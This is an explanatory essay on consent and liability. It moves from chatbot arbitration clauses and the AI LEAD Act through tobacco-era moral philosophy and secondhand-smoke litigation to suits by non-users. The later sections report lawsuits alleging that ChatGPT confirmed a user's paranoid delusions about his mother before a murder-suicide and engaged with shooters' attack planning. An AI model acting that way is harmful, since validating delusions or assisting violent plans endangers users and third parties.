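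She said that after she sued in December 2024, the company forced the family into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The contract capped the company's liability at $100. The company allegedly warned that the family would otherwise be "stuck in appeals for years". She said that when the family started an arbitration to try to cancel the contract, the company refused to take part.

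A Character.AI spokesperson denied to Ars Technica that the company had ever offered her $100 or asserted that its liability in her case was limited to that amount. The contract could still contain the cap she described, even if the company never invoked it. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle suits by families in several states, including Texas, so a court is unlikely to rule on the clause in her case.

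An arbitration clause changes who decides a claim, but the arbitrator can still award full compensation or strike down a cap on damages. An enforceable cap nearly wipes out the claim. If a child's treatment costs $100,000, a $100 cap leaves the family with 0.1 percent of that cost. Arbitration can also protect a company, because it usually takes place in private and without a jury. A.F. complained that Character.AI was fighting to keep her lawsuit out of public view.

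### Can a child cancel the agreement?

In California, minors can make most contracts but can also cancel ("disaffirm") them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. No special wording is necessary, and filing a lawsuit can be enough. If the minor dies, the heirs can cancel instead, so the Raines could presumably cancel any agreement that Adam made with OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue misuse, because that defense does not depend on a contract.

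Recent rulings have made a minor's power to disaffirm contracts less useful. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, a girl who played Coin Master, a mobile game with a slot-machine feature, had confirmed on a pop-up screen that she was over 18. Her mother sued, and their lawyers wrote to the company that the girl disaffirmed "all contracts" with it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers still sent the case to arbitration in December 2025.

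The terms contained a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the agreement is valid. Under federal law, a judge can decide a challenge aimed at that clause, but the arbitrator decides a challenge to the contract as a whole. The girl had challenged the whole contract, so an arbitrator had to decide whether she had disaffirmed, or cancelled, it. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork) contrasts this with *J.R. v. Electronic Arts*, a 2024 California case in which a minor had disaffirmed "any" contract rather than "all contracts", and the courts refused to order arbitration. It is hard to see why one word should matter so much. Lawyers can avoid the problem by naming the delegation clause in their letter, but few parents would think to do this.

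The Roblox ruling in February 2026 went further. A couple and their daughter, R.G., accused the company of improperly collecting data. The court accepted that R.G. had shown her wish to cancel the contract by suing in April 2025, but still ordered her to arbitrate. It thought it fair to bind her too because her parents had accepted the terms themselves, downloaded the app and supervised her use of it. It also reasoned that she had kept using Roblox until September, and could not keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens.

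The court found only slight unfairness in the take-it-or-leave-it terms, and wrote that the clear notice on the sign-up page "does not stink of oppression or surprise". The family's lawyers had not pointed to any specific unfair clause, so another family with a stronger argument might do better.

Both reasons for binding R.G. have limits. A parent who did not know about a chatbot account has not accepted its terms or supervised anything. The court also required a child to stop using the product in order to end the contract, and a child who cannot stop is poorly placed to do that. Neither decision concerned a physical injury or upheld a cap on damages, and neither judge found that a child had accepted a danger. Both rulings are consistent with the earlier New Jersey skate-park case, in which a mother could agree to arbitration for her son but could not sign away his claim.

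Since January 2026, California has also limited a dispute clause in a consumer contract to disputes over the transaction in which the customer accepted it, according to DLA Piper's *California narrows dispute resolution clauses in consumer-use agreements* (2026). Disney had earlier tried to use the terms of a free streaming trial to send a man's suit to arbitration after his wife died following a meal at a Disney resort in Florida. It dropped the attempt after a public outcry. The California law probably does not apply to older agreements, and companies may argue that federal arbitration law overrides it. The law applies the scope condition to contracts, but it would not help a user injured by the chatbot whose terms he accepted.

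### A bill to ban waivers

US senators Durbin and Hawley have proposed a broader rule, the *AI LEAD Act*, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken warranties. Companies could not use terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm, and any clause that did so would be unenforceable. A $100 cap on liability for a serious injury would almost certainly fail, and an arbitration clause that kept users out of court probably would too.

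The bill also covers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse of a product, which would weaken an argument like OpenAI's in *Raine*. It keeps the traditional rule that a developer need not warn of an open and obvious risk, but presumes that a risk is not open and obvious to a user under 18. A company could presumably try to rebut that presumption by showing that a particular 17-year-old understood the danger. The presumption applies only to failure-to-warn claims, and the bill does not abolish comparative fault, so a company might still argue that a teenager was careless.

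There is a reasonable case against banning waivers so broadly. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for free, and the bill counts financial loss as harm. If a company cannot limit its liability for a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, it may charge more or offer less. But the bill generally requires a user to prove carelessness, a defect or a broken promise, so a wrong answer alone would not make the company liable. The word "unreasonably" might also let companies cap their liability for business losses while remaining fully liable for injuries.

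The senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it does not appear to have passed either chamber. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. According to Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then.

### Promising safety and pleading danger

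On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. The states also dispute its claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, and they cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a "façade of safety". OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

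The terms of service offer the company little protection when a state sues it for misleading consumers. The state did not agree to the terms, and its case does not depend on whether any one user accepted a danger.

If the states prove this, the informed-choice defense will also be harder to use against individual users. A mother who lets her son use ChatGPT because the company told her it was safe has not accepted a danger the company denied. The appeals court in *Cipollone* reasoned similarly about Rose Cipollone's belief in Liggett's advertisements. A clause telling users not to rely on the output is also a weak defense against marketing that invites them to rely on it, particularly if the marketing is prominent and the clause is behind a link.

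OpenAI could answer that "safe" never means free of all risk. People call a car safe although they know it can crash, and a company should be able to describe real improvements without guaranteeing that nobody will be hurt. How strong that answer is depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. It could still argue that a well-informed adult accepted a known risk if it had made only a general statement that it takes safety seriously, but not if it had given parents a specific assurance when it already had evidence that the product was harming children.

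## How much does a customer's consent excuse the seller morally?

Most customers in these disputes were misinformed, addicted or very young. Suppose instead that a 40-year-old woman who has never smoked reads about the risks, understands them, decides the pleasure is worth it and buys a pack. Whether her decision excuses the cigarette company depends on the moral effect of consent.

Philosophers usually treat consent as the waiver of a right. A patient has a right not to be cut open, and a surgeon who operates without her permission violates it. If she agrees to the operation, she waives the right for that purpose, and the surgeon does not wrong her even if the operation leaves her worse off.

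A patient's consent to surgery does not change what the surgeon owes to other people or make the operation a good idea. A surgeon who performs a pointless and dangerous operation because a healthy patient will pay for it acts badly, and other people can criticize him for agreeing even though the patient cannot complain that he cut her without permission. Similarly, a 40-year-old's consent may mean that a cigarette company does not wrong her by selling her a pack, but it does not show that the company is right to sell cigarettes.

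### Why respect a dangerous choice?

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for respecting such choices in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. He argued that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that they develop judgment by using it. Mill still allowed people to reason with someone, persuade him or plead with him (Cholbi 2016).

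In one of Mill's examples, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. An official may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if crossing is only risky, the official should warn him and let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill also accepted warning labels on poisons, because a buyer cannot want not to know that a product is poisonous.

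In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A nation can manage its own affairs foolishly without giving its neighbors a right to invade. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not really voluntary, but rejected hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary choices for the chooser's own good. By his standard, a ban on selling cigarettes to informed adults would need as much justification as a ban on smoking by those adults.

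Mill and Feinberg argue that an adult's decision about her own body deserves respect even when most people think it is a mistake. This is a better argument than the one in *Free to Smoke*, a libertarian article, that a government cannot restrict the freedom to smoke without violating freedom as a whole. That claim is too strong, because a country that makes drivers wear seat belts has restricted one choice and may leave its citizens free in nearly everything else.

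### Goodin's case against smokers' consent

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in *No Smoking* (1989) that few smokers have given the kind of consent that would excuse the seller. In his view, a smoker must understand and accept the particular risks, not just have heard that cigarettes are dangerous. He thought wishful thinking and the long delay before smokers fall ill kept many of them from understanding and accepting those risks.

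Goodin considered addiction an even more serious problem. Mill had argued that we need not respect a person's choice to sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that gives us a reason to respect his choices. Goodin argued that the same is true of even a well-informed decision to give up one's future will to an addiction. If Goodin is right, even the 40-year-old's consent is invalid.

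Comparing addiction to slavery goes too far, because an owner holds a slave by force, whereas most Americans who have ever smoked have quit. Baumeister (2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that smokers keep control over their actions but cannot easily stop their frequent desires to smoke. Becoming addicted is therefore more like signing a long contract with a heavy penalty for leaving. Such a contract can be valid, but we would want to know how well the signer understood the penalty.

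In *Smoking tobacco*, Shapiro (1994) defended smokers' choices in a discussion of irrationality, addiction and paternalism. The most promising defense is that a smoker who cares more about a daily pleasure than about her last ten years has not made a factual mistake. Goodin's standard of understanding may also invalidate too many choices. First-time parents cannot know what raising a child will be like, and they cannot easily reverse the decision, but we still treat it as valid. Smoking differs from parenthood, though, because most smokers want to quit, while few parents spend years trying to stop being parents.

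Goodin argued more convincingly that officials may override a preference that the person would rather not have. This applies to the many smokers who want to quit, but not to those who are content to smoke. Grill and Voigt (2015) defend a complete ban on cigarette sales. They acknowledge that some smokers are content and that a ban would fail to respect some people's autonomous choices, but argue that the gains in well-being and equality outweigh this. Their critics reply that such a ban treats adults like children.

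A tobacco company cannot tell whether a particular customer is content to smoke or has repeatedly tried to quit, but it knows roughly how common each kind is. If most of its customers wish they could stop, the consent of the others is a poor justification for the business as a whole.

### Having a choice and accepting the result

Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, asked why a person's choice should affect whether he can complain about a loss. In his main example, town officials have to move hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. Moving it will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people. The officials fence off the sites, post signs, cover the trucks, wet down the waste and warn residents to stay indoors. Several people are exposed anyway:

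- A man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk.
- A woman hears them but sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence out of curiosity.
- Another man hears them, forgets, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

The woman seems to have the weakest complaint because she knew the danger and chose to face it. Scanlon calls this explanation the Forfeiture View, which holds that a person who knowingly passes up a safe option gives up the right to complain. He rejects it as a basic principle. He argues that her complaint is weak because the officials gave her a good opportunity to avoid the danger, along with the other protections. The forgetful man never decided to take a risk, but he has no complaint against the officials either if they did enough to warn and protect him.

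*Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon 2013) distinguishes having a choice from making one. A gym that is closing tells its members that it will give any belongings they haven't collected by April 1 to charity. A member who forgets has not agreed to give away his shoes, but the gym may still donate them because he had a fair chance to collect them.

On this view, cigarette companies would not have to prove that a smoker consciously accepted the risk of cancer, but they would have to show that they did enough to protect her. A warning on the pack is like the sign at the waste site, but the officials there also built a fence and moved the waste to protect everyone's water. A company that advertises cigarettes warns people of a danger and then encourages them to expose themselves to it. If it also adjusts the nicotine to keep them smoking, it makes that danger harder to escape.

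On Scanlon's account, how much a smoker's choice excuses the seller therefore depends on the conditions under which the smoker chose. Someone who started at 15 in 1955, while the companies were denying the danger, chose under very bad conditions, which the companies could have improved by telling the truth. The 40-year-old has had decades of public warnings and can get help to quit. She is much more like the woman who climbed the fence, although she could still ask why the company did not make its cigarettes less addictive.

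The account also suggests when the state may protect people from themselves. Scanlon thinks paternalistic laws are likely to seem justified when a choice can lead to a very serious loss, people tend to choose badly under the circumstances, the mistake is common, and removing the option would do little to limit people's chances to express their own values. Smoking plausibly meets most of these conditions, but the last is disputable because some smokers regard smoking as part of how they want to live.

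The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who has examined Scanlon's view critically, cites studies in which people gave priority to preventing harm that the victims could not have avoided by choosing well. Participants were also generally willing to spend a lot to prevent avoidable harm. Most people seem to think that an opportunity to avoid a danger weakens a claim to protection but does not eliminate it.

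### Should higher stakes require stronger consent?

Scanlon allows that when the stakes are very high, as in marriage or signing away a fortune, only explicit and intentional consent may be enough. Feinberg similarly thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more fully voluntary it should be.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known version of this idea in *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book on medical decisions. They argued that the standard for judging a patient competent should rise with the harm the decision could cause. Suppose a man with mild dementia has pneumonia, and a safe antibiotic would almost certainly cure him. He might be competent to accept the drug but not to refuse it, because refusing could kill him.

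Critics such as the bioethicist Mark Wicclair found this asymmetry hard to accept. Accepting and refusing are answers to the same question, so a patient who understands it well enough to accept should also be able to refuse. A sliding standard may also tempt doctors to call a patient incompetent whenever they dislike the answer.

One way to answer much of this objection is to require the same understanding whether a person accepts or refuses, but stronger evidence of that understanding when a mistake could be fatal. A doctor would question the man more carefully if he refused the drug, but would not treat the refusal as proof of incompetence.

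This approach makes the usual evidence that smokers consent look weak. Even by Viscusi's estimate, smoking kills at least 18 of every 100 smokers. Shop assistants who sell cigarettes check the customer's age, but they don't explain the risks at length and check that the customer has understood them, as a surgeon would before an operation that dangerous.

A single pack of cigarettes does very little harm, but a cigarette company's business depends on people who smoke for years, so it should judge the stakes by the habit. The company could also object that nobody makes mountaineers pass an exam. The philosopher Daniel Halliday has defended licenses for smokers, which could make taking up the habit a more deliberate decision. Many adults would resent having to apply for one, and a license would not make it any easier to quit.

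### Dorfman and Pope on assumption of risk

In *Assumption of Risk, After All*, Dorfman (2014) argues that the legal defense rests on respect for people as free and equal. He imagines a marathon that the organizers carelessly hold in dangerous heat. An excited first-time runner does not notice the heat and collapses. An Olympic runner understands exactly how dangerous it is, decides to run anyway and also collapses. Dorfman thinks the organizers wronged the first-time runner but only harmed the Olympian, because her injury resulted from her own judgment, whether or not that judgment was wise.

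Dorfman holds that a person assumes a risk only by consciously choosing it. He objects that Scanlon's forgetful man was merely careless, which is a matter for comparative fault rather than assumption of risk.

Sugarman (1997), in *Assumption of Risk*, gives a reason to doubt that even the Olympian gave up her claim, which is that consenting to a physical danger is different from consenting to bear the legal loss. Dorfman replies that by choosing to face the organizers' carelessness she released them from their duty to her, so she had no breach to sue over. That is plausible for an athlete who wants to test herself, but less so for a tenant who climbs a dark staircase because the landlord refuses to fix the light. The tenant has put up with his carelessness, but it would be odd to say that he no longer owes her a safe staircase. *Rethinking Risk-Taking*, an article on English law, argues for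 abolishing the defense altogether, partly because courts treat people as having agreed to risks when they have not.

Dorfman answers the staircase case by requiring that people choose under fair conditions, especially when the choice concerns something essential such as food or work. He makes an exception for people who want the danger for its own sake. He uses this requirement to reject the Massachusetts ruling in the hatchet case, since the worker who chose to stay may have had no reasonable alternative. Voigt (2010), in *Smoking and social justice*, similarly argues that smokers choose to smoke in a sense, but that many do so in unequal circumstances that limit how far their choices can justify the result.

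The seller may not be responsible for the circumstances that limit a customer's choices. Suppose a restaurant sells the same hamburger to a wealthy customer and to a poor one who has few other affordable meals. Dorfman can explain why the poor customer should not bear the whole loss if years of such meals make him ill. It is harder to explain why the restaurant should bear it, rather than the public, if the restaurant treated both customers alike and did nothing to make one of them poor.

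Although cigarettes are not essential, Dorfman's account does not clearly hold an informed smoker fully responsible. When he discusses junk food, he assumes that its makers do not use addictive ingredients, and he adds that if they did, it would be hard not to hold them at least partly responsible. Cigarette makers did manage the dose of an addictive drug, so they cannot rely on his defense of assumption of risk without dealing with that exception.

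The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope defends the doctrine on different grounds. In *The Limitations of Tort Law as a Public Health Tool*, a short statement of his position, he argues that only people who lacked the information or the ability to protect themselves should recover damages, such as a customer who buys food falsely described as low in sugar. He argues that protecting people from themselves when they know the risks and make a substantially voluntary choice is a job for legislatures, since courts are badly suited to paternalism.

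Pope (2003) argues in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that the state may sometimes restrict even substantially autonomous conduct for a person's own good. One can therefore deny damages to an informed smoker and still support strict limits on cigarettes, a combination that companies rarely mention when they appeal to personal responsibility. Under Pope's rule, an addicted smoker could also argue that she was unable to protect herself. A suit over deception is not really paternalistic, because making a company pay for a lie does not stop anyone from smoking.

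### Is there only so much blame to go around?

Juries assign percentages of fault that add up to 100, but the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that moral blame is not a fixed amount to be divided this way. On his view, a customer can deserve more blame without the seller deserving less. If blame were fixed, seven companies that agreed to tell a lie would each be less guilty than one company that told the same lie alone, and adding an eighth company would reduce the guilt of the other seven.

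Suppose a used-car dealer knows that a car's brakes are about to fail but tells a buyer they are fine. The buyer's sister, a mechanic, offers to check them for free, but the buyer refuses because he wants to show the car to his friends that evening. The brakes fail and he breaks his leg.

The buyer was foolish, but the dealer is still fully to blame for the lie. He would have told the same lie, with the same knowledge and for the same money, if the buyer had had no sister and no way of checking the brakes. A court might still reduce the buyer's damages by 20 percent without implying that the dealer was any less dishonest, because the loss is a fixed sum and the court has to decide who pays for it.

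A customer's behavior can sometimes reduce the seller's blame, for example if it was too strange for the seller to foresee. Some philosophers also hold that people are less responsible for an outcome they only partly caused. A cigarette company could use this argument, since cigarettes cause illness only if someone smokes them. But the company expects people to smoke them, and its blame for deceiving customers does not depend on how sensibly they behave afterward.

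Consent is different from foolishness. If the buyer had known about the brakes and wanted the car only for spare parts, the dealer would not have wronged him by selling it. As Simons argues, consent is a distinct reason for denying a claim and cannot easily be reduced to the injured person's fault. The *Cipollone* jury did not separate the two. If Rose Cipollone knew the danger and faced it voluntarily, that may help excuse Liggett, but the fact that she acted unreasonably does not.

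### Permitting the sale and excusing the seller

Mill questioned whether a seller deserves the same protection as a customer. He thought society had to tolerate gambling, but found it much harder to decide whether a person should be free to run a gambling house. He would have let people drink, but he called alcohol dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restricting them.

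A legislature may permit a sale because a ban might create a black market, give the police too much power or deprive contented customers of something they value. None of these reasons excuses the seller. Lindblom, in *Are There Any Ethical Barriers to Effective Antismoking Measures?*, observes that the tobacco industry and its allies often attack tobacco control as paternalistic, while hardly anyone has held the industry's product development, marketing and sales to ethical standards.

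When a 40-year-old buys a pack of cigarettes, her consent covers that sale but not everything the company did beforehand. If the company designed its cigarettes to be hard to give up, it did so for all its customers, including those who would later want to stop. Even if she knew about the nicotine and wanted it, she cannot waive those customers' complaint about the design.

Consent also cannot excuse the methods a company used to obtain it. If an advertisement misled a man into smoking, the company cannot defend the advertisement by pointing out that he agreed to buy. Honest promotion is less objectionable, but it still weakens the company's claim that it merely supplied what people already wanted. A company that promotes its product also has little standing to complain when a government tries to change people's tastes in the other direction. Kniess, in *Shaping people's preferences*, argues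 that tobacco policy may try to change people's preferences as well as help them act on the ones they already have.

Making money from danger is not wrong in itself. A mountain guide does it, but she tries to bring her clients back safely and earns nothing extra if they cannot stop climbing, whereas a cigarette company earns more each year that a customer tries to quit and fails. A tobacconist who did not advertise, described the risks plainly and helped customers quit when they asked could reasonably say that an informed adult's consent excused the sale, but the large cigarette companies have seldom sold cigarettes that way.

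## What if the danger falls on people who never used the product?

A 40-year-old who buys cigarettes knowing the risks can give up her own complaint against the seller, but not that of a coworker harmed by her smoke. The coworker is a non-user, a person harmed by a product they neither bought nor used. The informed-choice defense fails the bearing condition for non-users because the person harmed is not the one who chose the risk.

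In 1976, a New Jersey judge held that a person's right to risk his or her own health does not include a right to endanger people who have to work nearby. Donna Shimp, an office worker at the telephone company New Jersey Bell, had asked for a smoke-free area at work, and the judge granted her request. The company had already restricted smoking to protect its sensitive equipment, according to *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, an appendix to a report from the US Department of Health and Human Services.

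### How secondhand smoke changed the argument

In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, warned the Tobacco Institute that nearly six in ten Americans believed smoking was hazardous to nonsmokers. Roper considered this the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. The pollsters reasoned that what smokers do to themselves may be their own business, but what they do to nonsmokers is a different matter. They advised the industry to develop and publicize medical evidence that secondhand smoke was harmless.

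Three years later, strong evidence pointed the other way. Takeshi Hirayama (1981), in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, reported on 91,540 nonsmoking Japanese wives aged 40 and over, whom he had followed for 14 years. Interviewers had asked husbands and wives about their habits separately. Hirayama then compared the wives' deaths from lung cancer, adjusting the rates for age and occupation:

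| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Adjusted deaths per 100,000 a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more cigarettes a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

Husbands' drinking did not clearly affect their wives' risk of lung cancer, nor did husbands' smoking clearly affect their wives' risk of stomach cancer. This makes it less likely that smokers' households were just unhealthier in general. The added risk for any one wife was small. Marriage to a heavy smoker raised lung cancer deaths from 8.7 to 18.1 per 100,000 women a year, or about one extra death for every 760 wives over the 14 years. A cigarette company could say that these women had chosen to marry smokers, but in 1965 hardly anyone could have told them that this might give them cancer.

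Most later studies found a smaller effect than the doubling Hirayama reported. Richard Peto and Richard Doll, in *Passive smoking* (1986), described the published results as consistent with an increase of 20 to 50 percent. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, cite a pooled estimate of 28 percent and report that more than 50 further studies have confirmed the link. Hirayama's estimate was therefore probably too high, but he was right that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

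The most serious objection was that some of the "nonsmoking" wives may have smoked. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so counting these women as nonsmokers would make a husband's smoke look more dangerous than it was. Peto and Doll accepted the point but noted that errors could also hide part of the effect, since everyone breathes some smoke.

The cigarette companies tested the objection with a study in Japan and planned to conceal their part in it. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* quotes a Philip Morris memo about naming an industry-funded research center as the sponsor to "hide" the companies' involvement. British American Tobacco's chief scientist helped run the project, but his name did not appear on the published paper. Its sole author, an industry consultant, reported that urine tests contradicted 22 women who said they had never smoked. He disclosed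 tobacco funding but not the companies' role in the research. The urine tests could be accurate despite the concealment, but the survey covered only 400 women and could not outweigh the studies that followed.

In public, tobacco companies often treated smoke as a question of manners. During the 1970s they answered calls for nonsmoking sections with appeals to courtesy, choice and freedom. Philip Morris later promoted "accommodation", under which restaurants and hotels would make room for both smokers and nonsmokers, and gave money to hospitality associations that spread the message. Courtesy would be a sensible answer if smoke only smelled unpleasant, but smoke is carcinogenic, and good manners do not make it less toxic.

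Philip Morris also had a commercial reason to oppose smoking bans. In a 1994 speech quoted in SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Magazine 890300*, Ellen Merlo, one of its vice presidents, told suppliers that if smokers could not light up at work, in stores or in restaurants, they would smoke less and many would quit.

### The flight attendants' case

Flight attendants could not step outside to avoid passengers' cigarette smoke. Norma Broin, a nonsmoking attendant, blamed it for her lung cancer and sued the cigarette manufacturers on behalf of nonsmoking cabin crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Award Upheld in Tobacco Suit*, hers was the first class action against US tobacco companies to reach trial. The attendants alleged that the companies had known about the danger to nonsmokers and hidden it.

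The attendants wanted the job, and the airlines could have offered it without the smoke. A judge in 1900 might still have ruled that attendants who kept flying had accepted the smoke, as the Massachusetts court ruled that the worker hit by a hatchet had accepted that danger.

The companies settled in October 1997, four months into the trial. HHS reports that they agreed to pay $300 million for a research foundation and $49 million for the attendants' legal fees and costs, and to support a ban on smoking on flights to and from the United States. They admitted no wrongdoing. The Spokesman-Review noted that the attendants received no money, only the right to sue individually on easier terms.

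About 3,200 of the roughly 60,000 attendants had sued by the time the first of these cases ended. Nobody could say that Marie Fontana, who brought that case, or Lynn French, another attendant, had chosen to smoke, but that did not guarantee them compensation. The jury decided that Fontana had not proved that smoke caused her illness, according to California Healthline's *Jury Rules Against Flight Attendant in Tobacco Case*. French won $5.5 million for chronic sinusitis. Tobacco Control Laws' *French v. Philip Morris, Inc* explains that under the settlement she had to prove only causation. The judge later cut her award to $500,000, i-law's *Tobacco update* reported.

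### The drunk driver's victim

Alcohol companies' appeals to personal responsibility have the same gap, because a drinker who chooses to drive can hurt other people as well as himself. In 2023 about 12,400 people died in American crashes that involved a drunk driver, and roughly four in ten of them were not the drunk driver.

Many states have "dram shop" laws, which let people injured by a drunk customer sue the bar that served him when he was visibly drunk. The drinker often cannot sue the bar for his own injuries, so his choice to drink can defeat his claim without defeating the victim's. Victims have had little success suing brewers, which is reasonable because a brewer, unlike a bartender, cannot see that a customer is drunk. A chatbot company may be closer to the bartender, since it can have evidence of a user's state of mind in the conversations.

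### When someone else used the chatbot

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, in Greenwich, Connecticut. He killed her and then himself in August 2025. That December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in the first case to link a chatbot to a homicide, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). ChatGPT allegedly confirmed Soelberg's beliefs that his mother was watching him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents. In the complaint, her lawyers say that she "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she couldn't see. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, but did not address the merits of the case.

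Soelberg's estate has sued OpenAI separately. In 2026 a federal judge refused to halt that suit in favor of his mother's, partly because OpenAI may have known different things about the danger to him and the danger to her, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The defenses may also differ, since OpenAI could argue that Soelberg accepted its terms or misused the product, while Adams did neither.

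Other suits concern shootings. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 attack at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI denies that it knew of the plan or had a duty to warn, and has also raised a free speech defense. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

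The largest group of claims comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not tell the police. The province alleges that safety staff recommended telling the police and that company leaders, including Sam Altman, overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting.

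Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI on September 2, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province sued on September 21 and wants OpenAI to help pay for mental health care and a new school. Its attorney general also says the company refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified calling the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

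### What a stranger still has to prove

A waiver applies only to the rights of the person who makes it. The terms of service that OpenAI cited against Adam Raine's parents cannot bind Suzanne Adams, who had no agreement with the company. A seller can make a business customer promise to reimburse it for strangers' claims, but those strangers can still sue the seller.

A bystander who sues must show that the company owed her a duty. Courts have been generous to bystanders hurt by defective products. In 1969 the Supreme Court of California let the occupants of one car sue the maker of another that had swerved into them. It reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than buyers, because buyers at least have a chance to inspect what they buy.

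The law is less helpful when the immediate danger is another person's crime, because people generally have no duty to prevent one. In 1976 the same court made an exception for therapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI may encounter similar threats, but it does not examine its users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

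Adams's estate can partly avoid this problem by arguing that ChatGPT itself made Soelberg more dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs face it more directly because much of their case is that OpenAI kept silent. If OpenAI had to report every violent conversation, police would receive reports about novelists and angry teenagers, and users would lose a good deal of privacy. That is a reason for a high reporting threshold, but a weaker reason for overruling staff who had read the conversations and thought the police should know, if that is what happened.

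Causation may be even harder to prove. The estate itself says Soelberg was unstable before he encountered the version of ChatGPT at issue, and the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Owen (2026) reports British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. But a call in June 2025 would have worked only if the police response had prevented an attack almost eight months later.

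A user's conduct can also reduce what a stranger collects, even though it doesn't count as the stranger's consent. If a California jury assigned Soelberg most of the fault, OpenAI might owe only its own percentage of the damages for losses such as companionship.

### Why not forbid every risk?

Risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs, is part of ordinary life. Every car trip carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian who never agreed to it. These cases suggest a rule that nobody may endanger another person without that person's consent, but such a rule would forbid driving altogether. Drivers could not ask everyone along the route, and even if they could, one refusal would be enough to rule out the trip.

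An example helps to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In one town, 10,000 drivers endanger one another equally, and each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because of the others. In another, a factory's fumes give each of 1,000 neighbors a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. On average, both activities kill one of these people every ten years:

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

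Suppose that driving is worth $5,000 a year to each driver, and that a resident who never drives faces the same risk from traffic and gains $1,000 from ambulances and deliveries. The factory earns $5 million a year for owners who live elsewhere, while each neighbor saves $20 on its products. Government agencies often price small risks by valuing a death at around $10 million, which gives these results:

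| Person | Yearly cost of the risk | Yearly benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | $100 | $5,000 | +$4,900 |
| Resident who never drives | $100 | $1,000 | +$900 |
| Factory neighbor | $1,000 | $20 | −$980 |

Both activities would be justified if we simply added up gains and losses, since the factory produces about $5 million in benefits for $1 million in risk. But the neighbors bear that risk for the owners' benefit.

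Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued in 1974 that people may sometimes impose a risk if they compensate those they endanger. He also thought that a society that bans a risky activity may owe something to the people the ban disadvantages, such as a driver with epilepsy who must now take taxis. Compensating people after they are harmed works well for broken windows, but nobody can compensate the dead, and if a danger reached all of humanity there might be nobody left to pay. The factory could instead pay for the risk in advance, giving each neighbor $1,000 a year and still keeping $4 million. But the factory would then set the price, and a neighbor who would have refused $1,000 would have to accept the risk anyway.

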